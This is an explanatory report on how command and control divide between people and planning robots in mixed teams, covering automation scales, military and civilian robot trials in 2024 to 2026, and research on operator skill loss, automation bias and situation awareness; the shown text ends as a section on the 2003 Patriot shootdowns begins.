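# Command and control in mixed human-robot teams when the robots plan and decide

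## What do command and control mean in a team of people and robots?

A mixed human-robot team is a group of people and robots whose tasks depend on each other and serve one goal. Examples are a fire brigade that sends a tracked robot into a collapsed building, an infantry platoon with a driverless supply vehicle, and a taxi company whose staff remotely help self-driving cars past obstacles. For most of the history of robotics, the people in these teams planned and the robots carried out movements or fixed routines. This is still usual in armed forces, where most robots work by remote control, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). But some robots now receive a goal, plan how to reach it, and change the plan when conditions change.

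Robots that plan and decide raise three questions. The first is how people should relate to the machines, since somebody who used to steer a robot now has to direct it. The second is what such a team needs in order to succeed. The third is how to organise command, which means deciding how much authority to keep at the centre and how much to leave with the people or robots on the spot. Armies have a decentralised tradition called mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and the desired end state (the "commander's intent") and the subordinate chooses the method. Whether this tradition carries over to machines is in dispute. So is the demand for "meaningful human control", which is that people should understand a machine well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. Both disputes depend on what "command" and "control" each mean, although people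 usually use the two words together.

### Command is not control

The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), Australia's top-level doctrine on command, offers a usable way to separate command from control. It lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. A commander has the first three and does the last two. Roughly, responsibility is the duty to get the task done, and accountability is the duty to answer for it afterwards. The doctrine covers accountability at some length because the Afghanistan Inquiry, an official investigation into the conduct of Australian special forces, had found earlier doctrine lacking on that point.

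Control is narrower than command. In the Australian definition, it is authority over part of what another organisation does, including responsibility for implementing orders. Hepworth and colleagues summarise command as leadership and control as execution.

At the collapsed building, the officer in charge of the rescue exercises command by deciding that finding survivors comes before saving the structure, that no person or machine enters the east wing, where gas is leaking, and that the search ends at nightfall. A second person, at a console, exercises control by sending the robot round a fallen beam and pulling it back when a track starts to slip. An inquiry into a survivor's death will examine control if the survivor died because the robot took the slow staircase, and command if the death was in the east wing.

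Engineers also use "control" for something much narrower, such as the feedback that keeps a motor turning at the right speed. The definitions in this report fall between military and engineering usage. Command is the authority to set a mission's purpose and limits, with responsibility for the result. Control is directing and correcting how the team carries out the mission. The commander holds command, and the operator exercises control. "Operator" here means the person who directs one or more robots, whatever their rank. In a small team, one person may do both jobs.

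Of the five elements of command, a planning robot most clearly shares in decision-making. Hepworth and colleagues want the rest to stay with people, an arrangement they call "human command, AI-supported control". The division is less clear in practice. If the search ends at nightfall and the robot picks the order of the rooms, its choice determines which rooms go unsearched, and that begins to look like a choice about whom to rescue. Hepworth and colleagues treat command and control as two ends of a spectrum, with most real arrangements somewhere in between.

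### What it means for a robot to plan

In this report, a robot "plans" or "decides" when its software compares possible actions against a goal and selects one. The words are awkward for a machine, and this process does not imply understanding or will.

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) distinguishes between "automated" and "autonomous" systems. An automated system follows a rigid set of rules and leaves every other decision to an operator. An autonomous system can form several courses of action by itself and select one to meet an objective that somebody else has set. A planning robot is autonomous in this sense. It receives a goal and limits, chooses its own sequence of actions, and revises the sequence as conditions change.

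The robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, updates an internal model of them, uses the model to choose actions that should bring the goal closer, acts, and compares the result with the model's prediction. If the two differ enough, it plans again.

Suppose the search robot has three rooms left and one person is missing. From the building's records and the time of day, its software estimates a 50% chance that the person is in the workshop, 30% for the office and 20% for the store. For simplicity, assume that the workshop takes 10 minutes to reach and search, the office 3 and the store 5, whatever the order. A sensible rule is to start with the room that offers the greatest chance per minute. That is 10% a minute for the office, 5% for the workshop and 4% for the store, so the robot goes to the office first.

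Then its laser scanner detects rubble across the corridor, and the detour raises the time for the office from 3 minutes to 12. The office is now worth only 2.5% a minute, so the robot moves it to last place. The robot would need 20 minutes on average to find the person if it kept the old order, but it needs about 16 with the new one (workshop, store, office). It changed course without being told to, and its goal is still the same.

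People still made important decisions in this example. Somebody chose to minimise the average time to find one person rather than to clear as many rooms as possible before dark, and somebody supplied or approved the estimates of where people were likely to be. A planning robot selects the means, but it does so using a measure of success it was given.

### One robot, three arrangements

The same search robot can work under very different divisions of labour.

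In teleoperation, an operator drives the robot remotely with a joystick while watching its camera picture, and she decides every turn, stop and change of speed. This depends heavily on the radio link. With a delay of a second, she sees the robot where it was a second ago, steers to correct an error that has already changed, and overshoots. Operators cope by moving the robot a little, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving it again, which is safe but very slow.

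Supervisory control means setting goals for a machine that acts by itself, watching it, and stepping in when needed. The operator now marks a doorway on a map. The robot's computer reads the sensors, steers round the debris, halts at the door, reports, and waits for the next instruction. She chooses which places to visit and in what order, and leaves the driving to the robot. Because the fast feedback between sensors and motors runs on board, a poor link delays the next instruction but no longer disrupts the driving. The idea comes partly from undersea work, where murky water limits what cameras can show and depth makes human divers expensive and puts them at risk. It had spread by the time the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

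In delegation, the operator gives the robot a whole task and states what it may decide and what limits it must respect. For example, the operator might tell it to find anyone alive on the second floor, stay out of the east wing, and return with a fifth of its battery left. The robot chooses the rooms, their order and the route, and changes these if a corridor is blocked. The operator can still amend the task or call it off. Delegation differs from supervisory control only in degree, since marking a doorway for the robot also sets a goal, though a very small one. Under delegation, the robot plans more of the work itself between human instructions.

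Command stayed with the officer in charge of the rescue while control moved in steps from the operator to the robot's software. The officer decided that the second floor needed searching, closed the east wing, and will answer for both decisions.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of such steps is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which lists ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates the scale more briefly, and the table below paraphrases that version. The right-hand column applies it to the search robot where a corridor splits in three.

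| Level | What the computer does | At the split in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator looks at the video and steers |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows three corridors |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the two that are passable |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen highlights the left corridor |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot waits for a click, then turns left |
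| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot turns left after ten seconds unless the operator presses stop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot turns left and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The robot turns left; the reason is in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The robot turns left; a report follows only if the software rates the turn as important |
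| 10 | Decides everything and takes no account of the person | The robot turns left, with no report and no stop button |

The main change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts. From level 6 on, the robot goes ahead unless a person stops it, so an operator who is distracted, overloaded or cut off has in effect approved the action. From level 8 on, the person may never find out what the robot did.

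The scale is useful, but people have relied on it too heavily. Sheridan later remarked that others had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale mainly covers choosing an action and carrying it out. In a search, someone or something must also look down a corridor and work out what is there before anyone can choose it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different degree. They wanted to give designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, arguing that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

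Here is the search robot again, with two different settings of its software.

| Function | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | The robot points its own sensors at gaps in the map | The operator aims the camera |
| Analysing it | The robot merges the readings and marks likely survivors | The operator studies the raw heat images |
| Choosing an action | The robot proposes a room and waits for approval | The robot picks the next room |
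| Carrying it out | The robot drives itself | The robot drives itself |

It is hard to say which setting is more autonomous, because in A the robot perceives for itself but is not allowed to choose, while in B it chooses for itself but depends on the operator to tell it what the images show. A single autonomy score would average these different abilities, and two teams with the same score could need quite different operators, training and screens. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, takes a similar view in its safety framework for aircraft automation. It says that designers automate particular tasks rather than the aircraft, and that "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a term to base requirements on.

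The ten levels also don't show how much the operator in setting A depends on the robot. She approves every room, which appears to put her in charge of where to go next, but she relies on a map that the robot drew. If a survivor lies under cold wet plaster and the software leaves no mark there, she never gets to choose that room. Hepworth and colleagues point out more generally that a system which only fuses sensor data into a common picture for commanders can still influence the decisions people make, even though it makes no recommendations or decisions itself.

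So a robot's level of autonomy is a poor guide to who is in command. A junior firefighter steering a robot with a joystick works at level 1. He has complete control of the robot but no command, because someone else set the purpose and the limits. A robot at level 7 may be under very tight command if its task is small, its boundaries are firm, and an officer reads every report and can recall the robot. At the top of the scale, though, autonomy can weaken command. If the robots report only when their software decides to, the commander keeps formal authority but has little information on which to base a new order.

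### In the loop and on the loop

Policy debates often use two terms from this field, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human is in the loop when the robot cannot take a given action until that person approves it, as at level 5. A human is on the loop when the robot acts by itself but the person watches and can step in, as at level 6, and at level 7 if the action takes long enough to interrupt. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time.

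These labels fit single actions better than whole machines. An operator can be on the loop for driving and in the loop for opening a door that may have fire behind it. Being on the loop also depends on having the time and attention to intervene. Ten seconds is plenty of time to veto a turn when the operator is watching one robot, but very little when the operator is watching twelve.

A commander can also move between being on the loop and in the loop during a task. Hepworth and colleagues describe a hypothetical military case in which an uncrewed ground vehicle drives a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander approves a route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. When dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the travel time, and sends a short message.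 The commander is on the loop at this point. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, which is over the limit, so the vehicle sends the commander a report. This should put him in the loop, but the message fails to get through and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. His approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

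## What do robots in such teams decide for themselves today?

The vehicle with the wounded soldier is a hypothetical example from Hepworth and colleagues. The machines that armed forces and companies were using in late 2026 decided less for themselves than that vehicle does. Most worked out how to reach a place that a person had picked, and some also picked out objects for a person to look at. None of the military robots described below chose its own mission. Where it is clear who authorised the use of a weapon, a person did.

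How much a case proves depends on whether it was a demonstration, a trial or routine use. In a demonstration, developers show that a system can work, usually for a short time and under conditions they have prepared. In a trial, the intended users work with it for longer, partly to find out where it fails. In routine use, people rely on it for their ordinary work.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four driverless off-road vehicles across a firing range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. They came from its RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). US European Command had asked for the demonstration to find out whether such vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of its troops, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026).

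The Fort Knox mission began with a simulated tip-off from satellite images. The operator assigned the mission to the vehicles and watched from a control room. An operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor to set a route, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the Army's own report. The vehicles then assessed the ground with their sensors and drove themselves.

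One vehicle went up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, its software detected a possible target and the vehicle stopped. Two more vehicles moved forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle then came over the ridge to assess the result.

The operator received every detection as a cropped image and decided how to respond. One option was to launch an explosive drone. In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, described the movement and the detections as autonomous but said the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". On the ten-level scale, firing is therefore at level 5 and driving at around level 7.

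As with the rescue operator's map, if the software overlooks a tank, nobody gets to decide what to do about it. The Army has published no figures on hits, misses or response times, OKDiario notes, so it is unknown how often this happens.

It is also unclear who assigned the vehicles their roles. Gregory lists movement, detection and tracking as autonomous, but he doesn't list the decision to make one vehicle the scout and two others its cover, which is closer to what a platoon leader does. If the developers wrote these roles into the software beforehand, the vehicles planned their routes but not the operation. DARPA intends to repeat the exercise with soldiers in December 2026 and wants their opinions.

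Soldiers had already used RACER vehicles in the autumn of 2025. At Fort Hood, Texas, an engineer brigade used one to carry a mine-clearing charge, a line of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield. In November, at the National Training Center in California, a cavalry regiment playing the enemy sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. The California exercise is stronger evidence than the Fort Knox demonstration because the soldiers had live opponents. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but doesn't report how many times soldiers had to step in.

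RACER mainly adds judgement about terrain. The software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors and does not need GPS or a mapped route. It uses the evidence so far and earlier experience to predict what lies beyond the range of its sensors. DARPA compares this to a driver who reaches the top of a hill and expects the road to continue on the other side, but slows down on seeing traffic cones and a badly parked car. According to DARPA, adapting the software to new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

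### One jet, three ways of commanding it

The MQ-20 Avenger is an unmanned jet made by General Atomics. The US Air Force uses it as a stand-in for its planned "collaborative combat aircraft", which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Three tests show how differently people can direct the jet.

In the first, announced in February 2026, a pilot flying an F-22 fighter ordered the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). A new waypoint leaves the aircraft little to decide, but an order to patrol an area may leave turns, speeds and timing to the software.

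In another test, the pilot sat in a parked F-35 and used a tablet to send similar commands through a satellite in low orbit. The drone sent back its position, altitude and speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Airforce Technology reports that the flight lasted three and a half hours. The test showed that the tablet, the link and the drone's software work together over a long distance, but it could not show whether a pilot can direct a drone while also flying a fighter, as the job will require.

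In the Navy's test off the coast of California in September 2026, staff wrote a mission plan specifying what the MQ-20 should do and when, according to Ceder (2026). They sent the plan to the aircraft and watched it carry the plan out without a stream of commands. Because people planned the mission, the test looks more like automation than autonomy by the National Academies' distinction, although the software may have chosen how to fly each part of the plan.

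The Navy eventually intends planners to use this tool, which it calls Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, to set the aircraft's behaviours, rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Atomics wins Navy CAMP project for AI-driven mission planning and autonomy*. Such a threshold might be how certain the software must be before it treats a radar contact as hostile. A planner who sets it to 90% instead of 99% makes part of a decision about a future target, perhaps hours before the target appears. The 5% limit on the ambulance's detour works in the same way, with less at stake.

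### Swarms, breaching trucks and the war in Ukraine

Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, had two groups of companies demonstrate drone swarms under realistic conditions, then gave the Army a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. The Army has experimented with it for eight weeks and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. The brigadier in charge of capability plans described a true swarm as robots that people command as a group.

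That definition is useful for describing how the person gives orders, but it doesn't specify where the planning happens. A central program could work out all eight flight paths and send each aircraft its own, or the aircraft could exchange information and divide up the area among themselves. The operator might see the same screen either way. The difference becomes visible if the link to the central program fails, because aircraft that plan among themselves can keep dividing the work as long as they can still reach each other. Dstl calls its approach "collective control" in its announcement but doesn't specify which of the two it means.

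The US Army tried a more varied group of machines at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. The exercise, Project Sandhills, used driverless trucks, drones, mine detectors and defences against enemy drones to get through obstacles and minefields. One truck, a converted Ford pickup from the company Forterra, drove itself through the area while drones attacked it. An "automated turret" on the truck destroyed the drones, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). An October article in Military Times describes an anti-drone turret at the same exercise that fired only with a person's authorisation. If both articles describe the same turret, it probably found and tracked the drones automatically, while a soldier decided whether to fire.

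In November the Army followed with a live-fire demonstration in Germany to compare options for future units. The demonstration combined drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

Ground robots are in routine use in the war in Ukraine, where they decide least for themselves. They bring supplies to the front and carry wounded soldiers back. But two retired American soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, observe in Military Times's October article that most are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. The benefit comes from moving the driver out of danger, which takes only a joystick and a radio link. According to Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable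 ones Ukraine is buying. An army that expects to lose a robot within days has less reason to pay for a good onboard planner.

### Warehouses, inspection rounds and searches

Civilian robots are in wider routine use, mostly in places that people have arranged to suit them. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. In its best-known system, low wheeled robots lift shelves and bring them to workers, who remove the goods. Central software does most of the planning. It uses data on all the orders and robots to choose which robot fetches which shelf, and coordinates traffic so that the robots don't block each other. Each robot's own computer keeps it on its path and stops it if something is in the way. Amazon said that DeepFleet, an AI model for this central coordination, would cut the robots' travel time by 10%.

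A warehouse can have very capable planning even though its robots plan very little themselves. This works because the network is reliable, the floor is flat, and people stay out of the areas where most of the robots drive. A vehicle on the far side of a hill has none of these advantages, so DARPA puts much of the planning on board.

Inspection robots fall in between. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inspects factories and power plants. An operator first leads it along a route and marks where it should take a photograph or a temperature reading. Spot then repeats the route by itself, walks around obstacles, and can take another recorded path if one is blocked. People choose what to inspect and usually decide what to do about a problem such as a hot bearing.

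Searching a disaster site is harder, since nobody can record the route in advance. The best public test was the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in 2021, where teams of robots looked for objects and dummy survivors in tunnels and caves. Only one person per team could supervise the robots during a run. The robots explored and mapped by themselves, often out of radio contact, and the supervisor checked many of their finds before reporting them to the judges. This was a competition on a prepared course, and at real disasters rescue crews have mostly driven their robots by remote control.

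The US military is now testing the civilian approach on its own roads. In November 2026, self-driving cars and vans arrived at Fort Benning, Georgia, for a contest among five teams of companies. Human drivers will map the approved routes during the first weeks, and each vehicle will carry a safety driver before any switch to driverless operation, according to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*. The Pentagon has more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks on its bases, and many stand idle because it lacks modern tools for dispatching them. Better central dispatch could therefore provide some of the savings even with human drivers.

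### New commands and a much larger budget

The American armed forces are creating organisations for these machines before the trials have finished. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of the US Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which is to bring autonomous systems into the Army's aviation, armoured, artillery, supply, engineer and training units. Its priorities include driverless combat vehicles, mine breaching, reconnaissance and teams of crewed and uncrewed machines, and are supposed to reach the field by fiscal year 2028, Military Times reports.

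Most of the money is elsewhere. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million or so the group had previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*. The request comes to nearly $74 billion with all other spending on drones and defences against them. In April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which is a multi-service headquarters under an existing joint command.

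These figures show how much the Pentagon expects from such machines, but they don't show that the machines can plan. The money has also only been requested, not yet appropriated. Training has started on a far smaller scale. In February 2026 the Army ran the first pilot of a three-week course for officers and sergeants who will lead units with robots (Murnin, 2026, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*).

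### What was claimed and what was shown

| Case | What the machine decided | What people decided | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACER, Fort Knox, October 2026 | Driving, detecting and tracking possible targets | The mission, the corridor, every engagement | Demonstration |
| RACER, National Training Center, November 2025 | Driving across unmapped ground | Where and when to scout | Trial within an exercise |
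| MQ-20 with F-22 or F-35 | How to fly the ordered manoeuvres | Manoeuvres and waypoints, sent during the flight | Demonstrations |
| MQ-20 with Navy mission plan, September 2026 | At most, how to fly each part of the plan | What to do and when | Demonstration |
| British eight-aircraft swarm | Some of the coordination; details unpublished | The task for the group | Trial |
| Project Sandhills, August 2026 | Driving | The task; firing, for at least one turret | Experiment with soldiers |
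| Ground robots in Ukraine | Little or nothing in most cases | Nearly everything, by remote control | Routine use in war |
| Self-driving vehicles on US bases | Driving on approved routes | Routes; a safety driver can take over | Trial |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Central software: jobs and traffic. Robot: following its path, stopping | Handling the goods | Routine use |
| Spot on inspection rounds | Steps, obstacles, alternative recorded paths | The route and what to check | Routine use |
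| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | Exploring, mapping, detecting objects | Priorities and many of the reports to the judges | Competition |

The claims go beyond the evidence mainly because people apply "autonomous" to a whole machine when it is true of one function. DARPA writes that its RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention", while Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, a video by the Army corps that used the system at Fort Hood, calls the same technology "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions can be right. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes a soldier in that brigade who ran several vehicles in training. He chose the destination and gave them a GPS location, but he didn't intervene in the driving, and the vehicles mostly found their own way.

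The trucks at Fort Bragg are also called autonomous in Forterra's marketing but semi-autonomous in the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*. Buyers use the stronger word too. The Marine Corps is spending $20 million on what Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, calls "fully autonomous" ground vehicles, and a production contract at least means that the Marines expect to use them. But even if a vehicle never needs a driver, a person still has to decide where to send it.

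Other claims are hard to assess because they leave out how the work was done. Forterra's spokesperson told Military Times that the company had completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine. If accurate, this record is more valuable than any demonstration in the table. But the figure doesn't distinguish evacuations in which the software drove from those done under remote control. To judge the autonomy, one would need to know how many of the 88 journeys the vehicle made by itself, how often an operator took over, and how many attempts failed.

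## What happens to the operator when the robot does the planning?

Even an evacuation where software does all the driving needs someone who can take over when it fails. How well that person copes depends partly on what they do the rest of the time, which changes a great deal when the robot does the planning.

Rowland and Hester, the retired soldiers who commented on Ukraine's ground robots, argued in September 2026 that a brigade can't use robots in large numbers if every vehicle needs a soldier continuously at the controls. They were writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. According to Military Times, they expect soldiers to start by operating one system, then supervise several, then coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed machines, and eventually command autonomous formations through mission command. This is an argument about where the Army should go,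 and few if any units have reached the last step.

### Four different jobs

An operator with one robot in the collapsed building needs to know how steep a staircase it can climb, how far its radio reaches, and how long its battery lasts. She watches its camera feed and chooses each turn or, with a better robot, each destination. If a track slips, she notices at once because the robot stops responding properly to her steering.

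When the operator has four robots, one per floor, each choosing its own rooms, she can't follow four videos, so she watches a map and a list of alerts. She needs to know roughly how far each robot should have got by now, because lateness may be the only sign that a robot is in trouble. Her main decision is which robot to attend to, and she can now make a new kind of mistake by spending five minutes helping the wrong one.

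When two firefighters also enter the building, she is coordinating a mixed team. She has to know how much air the firefighters have left and what they expect the robots to do. She watches the places where people and machines might meet, because a robot that replans its route may block a staircase somebody needs. She decides who goes first and who waits. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes an experimentation unit that works by the rule "No blood for first contact", meaning that robots should meet the enemy before soldiers do. Somebody still has to judge when the robots have found out enough for the soldiers to follow.

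The commander of a formation is further removed from the machines. He sets their purpose, area, authority and acceptable risk. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* gives two examples from opposite extremes: an order to find the enemy within a defined area, and an order, for a battle with no civilians present, to find and destroy targets there. The commander needs to know what the software does badly and whether the area really is free of civilians. He watches whether the mission still makes sense rather than how any one vehicle is driving, and decides when to change the limits or stop.

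Operators do much of this work before the mission starts. Ukrainian drone operators already launch some aircraft expecting jamming to cut the link within minutes, so the result depends on how well they have prepared the onboard software. The American army is still experimenting with whole formations. Its III Corps is to evaluate an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and its V Corps an autonomous breaching company, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026).

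The operator's earlier jobs remain at each step of this progression, even though each step looks like a promotion. When one robot out of forty gets stuck under a beam and its software can't find a way out, someone has to drive it by hand. That person hasn't been driving it, may not have driven any robot for months, and has to handle a problem its software couldn't solve.

### Bainbridge's ironies

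Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In her account, the designer thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them, so he automates whatever he knows how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which are an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

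Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target and correcting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own last correction. Because he takes over only when something is already wrong, he should be more skilled than average at that point and have less to do than usual.

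Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Robotics may be in a similar position now. Most of today's military robot operators drive by remote control, so they know what a slipping track looks like, but a soldier who starts out by directing a formation might never learn this.

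The operator also needs to know the current situation, which nobody can learn in advance. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who takes over a robot halfway up a staircase doesn't have that time, but she still needs to know where the robot is, what it has already tried and why it chose this staircase.

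The operator can't be expected to watch the whole time, because experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

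Her most serious objection is about checking decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person can't check in real time whether each decision is right, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". In the search with three rooms, an operator could have checked the robot's new order with a pencil, but not in a search with two hundred rooms and six robots that revise their plans every few seconds.

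Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to handle. I expect this to be worse with a planner, which can compensate in more ways.

 

If the search robot's left track weakens, for example, its software may keep choosing flat corridors and gentle turns. Each route looks sensible, and the operator learns of the fault only when no easy routes remain. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

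She bases her argument on other people's studies and on plants she knew of, including one where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control. She didn't measure how large these effects are.

### Losing the picture

Psychologists use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who could still intervene but no longer follows what is going on, which is slightly different from its meaning in policy debates. Such a supervisor has lost situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

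In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. Some participants made every decision themselves, some left the decisions to the computer, and others had levels of control in between. After the adviser failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work, since a person who has to choose must relate the facts to each other. If they are right, putting more facts on the operator's screen won't be enough to solve the problem.

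A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it. It leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite contrary information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both with students in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed the correct readings.

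This affects how much protection an approval step gives, such as the one at level 5 on the ten-level scale. If the operator automatically approves every request from the robot, the step adds a delay but very little protection.

### What 18 experiments measured

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how such drawbacks grow as a machine does more. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), or if it took over a later function as well.

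Many of the experiments didn't report the size of their effects, so the team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation brought a significantly better result, and −1 if every step brought a worse one. If the most automated of three systems does better than the other two, which tie, tau is about +0.82.

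| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine work and worse recovery, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, four found no difference and two found that workload went up. These results give only modest support to the Cipher Brief column's expectation that giving each person many machines will free the commander's mind and reduce the load.

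The drawbacks seemed to be greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as planning robots always do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin research group to which Onnasch belonged. That is enough evidence to justify testing planning robots for this problem, but not enough to base a design rule on.

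There are other reasons for caution. The participants in all but four of the experiments were students. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect, so a two-second delay can count the same as a crash. Finally, the automation in the experiments broke down completely, whereas a planning robot can also fail by producing a plausible but bad plan, which may be harder to notice.

The experiments closest to robotics don't all agree either. Li, Wickens and colleagues simulated the control of a robotic arm and found the pattern very clearly. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also caused the greatest loss of awareness of any experiment in the set. In two experiments with drones, more automation made routine performance worse when the task was planning routes and made no difference to it when the task was scheduling several drones.

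More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can foresee. They would rather study complex settings and draw design principles from those. This is a fair objection to applying a tau of −0.34 to a brigade, but a less convincing reason to ignore the problem, since similar failures have happened in real, complex systems.

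Recent tests have added less evidence than one would hope. In an Army Research Laboratory study of September 2026, 13 soldiers ran a formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some shared drones in a two-week simulation. People controlled the opposing force. Military Times reports that the soldiers adapted quickly and that their own ratings of workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The result is encouraging, and it comes from soldiers rather than students. But soldiers can have a stable workload and still have poor awareness, and the reported results don't cover how well they took over from failed automation.

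Studies of cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision also conflict, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation.

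### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically or with a crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They killed both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

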